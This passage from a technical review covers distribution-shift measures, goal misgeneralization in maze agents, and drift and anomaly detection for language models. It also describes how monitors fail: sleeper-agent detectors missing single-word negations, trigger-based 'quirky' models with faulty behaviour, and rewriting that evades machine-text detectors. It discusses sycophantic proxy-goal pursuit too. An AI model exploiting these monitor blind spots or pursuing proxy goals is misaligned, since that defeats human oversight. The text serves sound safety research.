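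Total variation is also hard to estimate. The 168 cells outside the corner allow about 4 × 10^50 wall layouts, so two samples of levels almost never have a level in common. Comparing the observed frequencies then gives a total variation of 1 whether or not the distribution has shifted. Better estimators help little. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) studies a distance equal to twice the total variation and shows that the best estimator with n samples is about as accurate as comparing frequencies with n ln n samples. With a million levels, the best estimator would be about as accurate as the frequency comparison with 14 million. For the related Hellinger distance, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that accurate estimation over S outcomes requires far more than S/ln S samples in the worst case.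 Here, S/ln S is about 3 × 10^48.

An engineer who knows which event to count doesn't have this difficulty. With 100 levels from each distribution, the difference in the share of levels with cheese outside the corner has a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. But the engineer has to know that the corner is the proxy to choose this event, and could then simply add levels with moved cheese to the training data.

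A domain classifier can instead search for an event whose probability differs between training and deployment, and that difference is a lower bound on the total variation distance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) constructs lower bounds of this kind that hold with high probability. The classifier might detect that the cheese has moved, but it would detect a change in the number of walls just as readily, so the bound does not show whether agents with different goals would behave differently under the shift.

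### When the wrong goal is good enough

Standard reinforcement learning is meant to maximize the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum. Let ε be the tolerance for this shortfall, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

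The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 1% and every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which behaviour is easier to learn. When α is zero, the risk remains even with perfect optimization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but different ones elsewhere, a training method that could produce any fully capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

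### Training against regret

The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy π whose worst-case regret is lowest:

minimize over π the value of: max over Λ of E_Λ [ best return on θ − return of π on θ ]

Here Λ is any distribution over levels θ. An adversary chooses Λ to maximize the regret. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse has to learn to look for it.

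Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α and β are. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

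The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce every level that may occur in deployment and the reward is correct in those levels. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to any shortfall. If the agent sees only part of the level, zero regret may be impossible, which can weaken the guarantee further.

Maximizing regret works better here as the adversary's objective than minimizing return. An adversary that minimizes return can wall off the cheese, so no policy can earn any reward and the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such an adversary, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of its collection in most settings. The resulting agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner.

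### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two approximations to minimax regret training with a baseline, domain randomization, which draws levels at random from the training distribution. The first approximation, prioritized level replay, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The second, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

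Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. One version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. The other, called the oracle, calculates the best possible return exactly, which would rarely be possible outside a toy problem.

The table shows the main results for the cheese maze next to the distances calculated above.

| α | Total variation | W1 (steps) | Domain randomization | Regret-based training |
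|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 10.8 | learns to find the cheese | learns to find the cheese |
| 1% | 0.98 | 11.9 | goes to the corner | learns to find the cheese |
| 0.001% | 0.99 | 12.0 | goes to the corner | ACCEL with the oracle still succeeds |
| 0 | 0.99 | 12.0 | goes to the corner | goes to the corner |

At an α of 1%, the two kinds of training start from the same distribution but produce agents with different goals. Regret-based training succeeds because it selects the rare distinguishing levels more often. The distance to deployment would be smaller if computed from the levels it selects, but an engineer who used only the original training data would miss this.

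In another maze, the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese. Domain randomization needed levels that distinguish the dish from the cheese in only about 1% of training. At 0.1%, it gradually stopped failing when training continued beyond 200 million steps, as the theorem would suggest if longer training lowers ε. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, domain randomization did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

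The agent's view of this maze repeats the dish in six layers but shows the cheese in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single layer for the dish, all the methods were fairly robust even at small values of α. The extra layers made domain randomization much more likely to fail. Copying a layer does not change the total variation, because each level still has exactly one view. So the goal the agent learns can change while the total variation stays the same.

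Regret-based training failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, replay could not select any, and ACCEL's restricted edits could not create them. When the edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented the failure even at an α of zero.

Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure in a third maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while deployment levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake does well in training but wastes time in deployment. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization here when it used the agent's best past return to estimate regret. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best past return was below what was possible and the estimated regret was too low. In the cheese maze, some agents missed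 the cheese in certain places when tested on 122 cheese positions with the same walls.

### Confining the adversary to a ball

The adversary in minimax regret training can choose levels at any distance from the training data. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, use an adversary confined to a Wasserstein ball. They train an autoencoder to compress each environment, such as an object for a robot to grasp, into a short list of numbers. A second network predicts the robot's cost, a measure of how badly it does, from these numbers. Starting from each training environment, the adversary changes the numbers to increase

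predicted cost − λ × distance moved

where λ is the price of moving, as in Wasserstein DRO. The autoencoder turns the result into a new environment, which joins the training data. Ren and Majumdar also limit how steeply the predicted cost can change, so environments with very different costs have to lie far apart. This is meant to make the distance reflect features that matter for the task, such as an object's shape, and not its colour. The adversary produced mugs with smaller openings, for example. Robots trained this way did better at grasping real objects than robots trained with domain randomization.

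The ball's limit on distance gives some protection against impossible environments. Without it, an adversary that only maximized loss might produce objects that no robot could grasp. Minimax regret doesn't need this limit, because every policy has zero regret in an impossible environment.

In the cheese maze, even a small ball would contain harmful shifts, because a radius of one step is enough to move the cheese to the next cell in every level. This short distance makes the shift look small to a monitor and lets an adversary use it even when limited to a small ball. However, an agent trained only on such levels might learn to search near the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the moved cheese to a region around the corner in training, regret-based methods learned to find cheese elsewhere in only some cases.

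Measuring the ball in a learned representation adds another difficulty. If the cheese is always in the corner in the training data, the autoencoder isn't trained to draw it anywhere else. The adversary might then be unable to produce a distinguishing level, whatever the radius.

### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, rewarding them for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second.

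Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first over 100 attempts. The 24 possible objects, some with unfamiliar colours or shapes, gave 276 pairs, each of which was a test environment.

Nothing in training required an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the choices as

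P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of these remaining pairs. This is an average over 298 agents, including 190 that trained with an additional, unrewarded object in some mazes.

The agents' preferences depended on which features the network learned most readily. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

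Earlier training also affected which features the agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a method called latent policy gradients. It summarizes an agent in ten numbers, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its two features. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, with a bonus for randomness whose strength is τ. If no other object is present and the simulation runs until the numbers settle, the goal's value becomes 1/τ and the value of each feature j changes by

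(1/τ − v) · K(j, g) / K(g, g)

Here v is the value of the goal object g before this stage of training. K, which Brown and Young estimate from the agents' choices, measures how strongly training on one feature or object affects another. The next table shows the formula's results with their estimates of K and τ, starting from zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
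|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already assigns value to red, so a red cross starts the second stage with much of the value it needs. That stage therefore adds less to the value of crosses, which reaches 0.36 instead of 0.97. The value of diamonds hardly changes.

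The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object for 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that considers only the last stage of training. If the comparison ignores attempts in which the agent reached neither object, the figures are 79.0% and 71.7%. These percentages come from the agents Brown and Young used to fit the method, but the method's average prediction error was only about 1% higher on held-out training sequences. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

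A distribution-shift distance describes only the data, so it cannot make such predictions. In the last two rows of the table, the agents train on the same two objects in opposite orders. Their pooled training data have the same distribution, so every distance from those data to a test maze is the same for both agents. Yet one agent values crosses more than twice as much as the other. Training order had a fairly small effect overall, since a version of the method that ignored it was still correct for 87.1% of pairs.

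Latent policy gradients need much more information than a distance does. Brown and Young had to train and test many agents to estimate K, and they knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training sequence, so the estimates may not apply to other agents. Both maze studies use toy worlds whose designers could list the possible goals and build levels to tell them apart. In a more complex environment, researchers may not know which goals to test.

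## Detecting shift in the inputs of language models

Unlike the researchers who built the mazes, a company that runs a service on a language model rarely knows exactly what the model was trained on. Developers often publish little about the training data. They also train these models in several stages, first on a vast amount of text and later on example answers, human preferences and tasks with automatic rewards. Each stage has its own distribution, so there is no single training distribution to compare a new prompt with.

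Operators compare current prompts with a reference set they choose, and the meaning of the distance depends on that choice. If the reference is last month's traffic, a large distance means that users have changed what they ask, but the model may have handled last month's prompts badly too. If the reference is the test set, a large distance means that the test results may not apply to real traffic. In both cases, a prompt can be new to the reference set and still be common in the training data. Updating the reference each month can also hide a slow change. If the share of legal questions rises by one percentage point a month at the expense of other topics, each monthly comparison gives a total variation distance of about 0.01, even though the distance from the first month reaches 0.36 after three years.

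### Counting prompts in clusters

Most methods start by turning text into vectors. An embedding model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a typical way to measure drift in these vectors. Most of them worked for Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software. Their method has five steps:

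1. Convert every text in the reference set into a vector.
2. Divide the vectors into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres so that the vectors lie close to them.
3. Record the share of reference texts in each cluster.
4. Assign each new text to the nearest of the same centres, and record the new shares.
5. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.

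If three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the reference prompts, and 30%, 30% and 40% of this week's, the divergence is 0.043 bits. Because the method compares only k cluster shares, it largely avoids the sampling problems of high-dimensional distances. With ten clusters, 600 new texts and a much larger reference set, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.003 bits.

Clustering also discards information. The shares don't reflect changes within a cluster or how far a text is from its cluster's centre. If users start asking about something entirely new, the method assigns their prompts to the nearest existing clusters.

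Gupta and colleagues tested six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They created drift in the posts and comments by changing the share of certain categories, and compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, responded poorly to drift. Two embeddings from OpenAI and one from Google responded well, though none was always best. Using more than 6 to 10 clusters, or more than about 256 numbers per text, did little to improve sensitivity.

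The method also detected a real change in searches on an online design platform. For two and a half months, the monitor compared each day's queries with a reference set of 500,000. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and the cause was a change in how the platform processed such queries.

Gupta and colleagues propose comparing embeddings by their sensitivity to drift. But their experiments measure how strongly the divergence responds to a change in the text, not whether the change makes any model perform worse. An embedding that responds strongly to harmless changes of topic would therefore score well.

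*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a newer test that uses the vectors without clustering them. The test counts how often the nearest neighbour of a reference point is also a reference point. With 100 reference points and 100 new ones, the expected count is about 50 (100 × 99/199) if nothing has shifted, and it approaches 100 as the samples separate. The computation grows more slowly than MMD's when the reference sample is small.

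Zakharov and colleagues use the test to compare a prompt with the model's response, to try to detect statements in the response that the prompt does not support. Each point is the vector that the model computes for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The test's stated false-alarm rate assumes that the points are independent, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so the actual rate may differ. Prompts from different users would be closer to independent.

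### Labels in place of embeddings

Privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading users' prompts. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe Microsoft's solution for an assistant in its office software. Only labels leave the protected system. A language model inside it labels each interaction on 17 dimensions, such as intent, formality and urgency, and ordinary code adds four more, such as language and length.

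For each dimension, Levit and colleagues compare the test set with a week of traffic, using the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is the square root of the divergence. They then shuffle the test set's shares among the categories many times and compute

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after shuffling)

Suppose 80% of real prompts are informal, compared with 60% of test prompts. The distance is 0.187 and the shuffled average is 0.270, so the alignment is 0.31. If the test set is split exactly 50–50, shuffling changes nothing, so the alignment is 0 even if the real split is nearly identical, such as 51–49.

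The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to overlapping dimensions. A test set that Microsoft staff wrote by hand for Excel tasks scored only 0.28. Levit and colleagues then generated synthetic prompts to match the labels of real traffic, and these scored 0.92. The method optimizes for this score, so the assistant's results are more informative. A language model judge rated the assistant's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old test set and 3.71 on the matched one. The old set probably overstated the assistant's accuracy, although the synthetic prompts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to real traffic.

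Drift in most of these labels is a poor indicator of harm. When Levit and colleagues tried to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, only seven dimensions had a stable relation to the ratings, and even the best reduced uncertainty about a rating by less than 3%.

More specific labels can help with diagnosis. For questions about spreadsheets, Levit and colleagues added labels for whether the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. Users were somewhat less satisfied with all four kinds of question, though no difference exceeded two standard errors. The engineers then found that their software was leaving out some of this information to save space, and restored it. But someone had to think of these labels beforehand, just as an engineer monitoring the cheese maze would have to know to count the levels with cheese outside the corner.

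### The missing "not"

Suppose an assistant usually receives the instruction "You may share this record with the insurer", and one day it receives "You may not share this record with the insurer". The correct action is now the opposite, but the two sentences have the same topic and differ by only one word. A harmless request for a poem about the sea would probably move the embedding much further.

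*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, to measure the effect of inserting "not" into a sentence. In one illustrative example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the sentence's similarity to its negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across nine embedding models, and its similarity to a close paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. None of the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation.

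Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity.

| How people rated the second sentence | Cases in which the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| Very dissimilar | 99% |
| Roughly similar | 52% |
| Very similar | 23% |

For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32, while a change of topic that lowers the similarity to 0.5 gives a distance of 1. If 1% of prompts gain a "not", W1 is at most about 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.003, which ordinary changes in topic would easily hide. Many of the altered prompts would also stay in the same cluster, so the method of Gupta and colleagues might not detect the change.

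The embeddings do contain some information about negation. Cao found that giving more weight to the components that respond to it greatly improved performance on tasks that depend on negation. Part of the problem is therefore the standard ground metric, which gives negation too little weight. Cao keeps the original weights for other tasks, since topic matters more in many of them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on synthetic examples.

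*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. It trains embeddings on pairs of clean and altered prompts so that the distance between them reflects the attack. This requires examples of the change the monitor should detect, which an operator may not have for an unforeseen failure.

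Monitors of a model's answers face a similar difficulty. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) looks for hidden, trigger-activated behaviour by measuring how far each answer's embedding lies from the average embedding of safe answers. A harmful answer that differs from a safe one by a single "not" might therefore go undetected.

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) instead score how unusual the change from one sentence to the next is compared with similar passages in a reference collection. In a test on US federal regulations, answers that the regulations supported scored 1.23 on average, and answers that the regulations contradicted scored 1.58.

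### Distances on a model's activations

An embedding describes the text, but an operator may care more about how the model processes it. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer. Mechanistic anomaly detection fits a distribution to the activations from trusted inputs and flags inputs whose activations lie far from it. The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to the spread of the trusted activations in that direction.

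To test such detectors, researchers need models that sometimes misbehave in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted the detector to easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether it could separate hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions without flagging the harmless shift from easy to hard.

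One method trains a probe at each layer of the model. Each probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a statement is true. The method then computes the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of all the probes instead of on the activations themselves. With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95.

The detector in this result could have succeeded just by noticing that the name was not Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. Detection got worse or did not improve on all but one of the tasks. With these changes, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B.

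The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC across all detectors, and the highest for any single detector, on four tasks for which both models had learned the faulty rule.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
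| Judging a city's population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Judging a review's sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but was no better than guessing, on average, for sentiment. The sentiment models clearly behaved differently for the two characters, so a weak quirk does not explain the failure. Johnston and colleagues fitted new detectors for each task, so the method itself failed to carry over to sentiment, not just one fitted detector. The best results are also optimistic, because an operator without labelled anomalies could not know which detector to choose.

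Trying several detectors may not help much, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For example, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour method had a correlation of 0.97. Both worked best where the activations for the two characters were already far apart. Detectors that also had access to unlabelled test data did modestly better.

It is also unclear whether the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two characters would give the same answer and 0.79 on questions where their answers would differ. The model may follow Bob's rule even when it gives the right answer, or the detector may still recognize the kind of name. In one arithmetic task, detection was good even though Mistral had hardly learned to treat the characters differently, which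 suggests the second explanation.

### When shift weakens the detector

A detector has its own reference data, so a shift can make it less reliable as well. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, analyse this for a detector of machine-written text. It computes a representation f(x) of length 1 from a language model's activations and gives each text the score

S(x) = κ (μ₁ − μ₀) · f(x)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are unit vectors in the average directions of machine-written and human text, and κ is a positive constant. The detector flags texts that score above a threshold τ, which Liang and Li set so that it flags a share α of human texts.

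Suppose the representations of human text then shift by a W1 distance of E. The optimal transport plan pairs each new text with an old one at an average distance of E. Since μ₁ − μ₀ has a length of at most 2, moving a representation by r changes its score by at most 2κr.

Now choose any margin ε. If a new human text scores above τ, either its partner scored above τ − ε or the two are more than ε/(2κ) apart. By Markov's inequality, at most a share 2κE/ε of pairs can be that far apart, because otherwise the average distance would exceed E. Apart from a small sampling error, this gives

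false-positive rate ≤ α + P₀(τ − ε ≤ S ≤ τ) + 2κE/ε

P₀ is the probability for human text before the shift. The same argument limits the share of machine-written texts that the detector misses, where P₁ is the probability for machine-written text before the shift and E is now the shift in that text:

miss rate ≤ P₁(S ≤ τ + ε) + 2κE/ε

These limits hold for every ε, so the user can pick the ε that gives the lowest one. If the density of human scores just below the threshold is a constant ρ, the best ε adds 2√(2κρE) to the false-positive limit. With 2κ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the limit rises from 1% to 3.8% when E = 0.001 and to 6.7% when E = 0.004. This bound grows with the square root of W1, rather than in proportion to W1 like the earlier bound for Lipschitz losses. The square root is much larger for small shifts, which reflects the fact that a tiny movement can push a text across the threshold.

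As before, the bound gives only the maximum harm a shift could cause. If human text moves away from the threshold, for example, false positives become rarer. An operator also cannot compute E separately for human and machine-written text without knowing which of the new texts humans wrote.

In experiments, the detector made more errors under some shifts. Liang and Li trained it on text from ChatGPT and set the false-positive rate to 1%. It detected 100% of new ChatGPT texts, but 92% of those from Google's PaLM and 83% of those from Claude Instant. A detector trained on Claude Instant's text, however, detected almost 100% of ChatGPT's. W1 is symmetric on any fixed representation of the texts, so it could not have predicted this difference. Deliberate disguise reduced detection far more. In a separate test, rewriting machine-written text to polish it cut the detection rate from 97% to 24%.

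The same argument applies to any detector that thresholds a score with limited slope, such as the unsquared Mahalanobis distance. The slope of this distance can be as large as 1 divided by the smallest standard deviation of the trusted activations in any direction, so the limit may be useless if they barely vary in some direction.

### Evidence on goal misgeneralization

None of these studies tests whether a detector can flag goal misgeneralization in a language model. The work on quirky models comes closest, but those models were trained on both kinds of behaviour, with a name indicating which to use. Goal misgeneralization can occur without a trained switch between behaviours, because the model can pursue the same proxy goal in training and deployment while only the situation changes.

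Suppose a model learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were nearly always right. When a user is wrong, the model still agrees, and its activations may look like those of ordinary agreement. If the activations do not reflect the user's mistake, no distance computed on them can reveal the failure, as with the CoinRun agent whose representation leaves out the coin. If they do reflect the mistake but the model does not use that information when answering, a detector might be able to catch the failure.

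To test directly whether a detector responds to conflicts between goals or only to unfamiliar prompts, researchers could train models on data in which two goals call for the same answers. They would then give the models two kinds of prompts, equally unusual in topic and wording. The goals would call for different answers to one kind and the same answers to the other. A detector that gave both kinds the same scores would be responding only to unfamiliarity.
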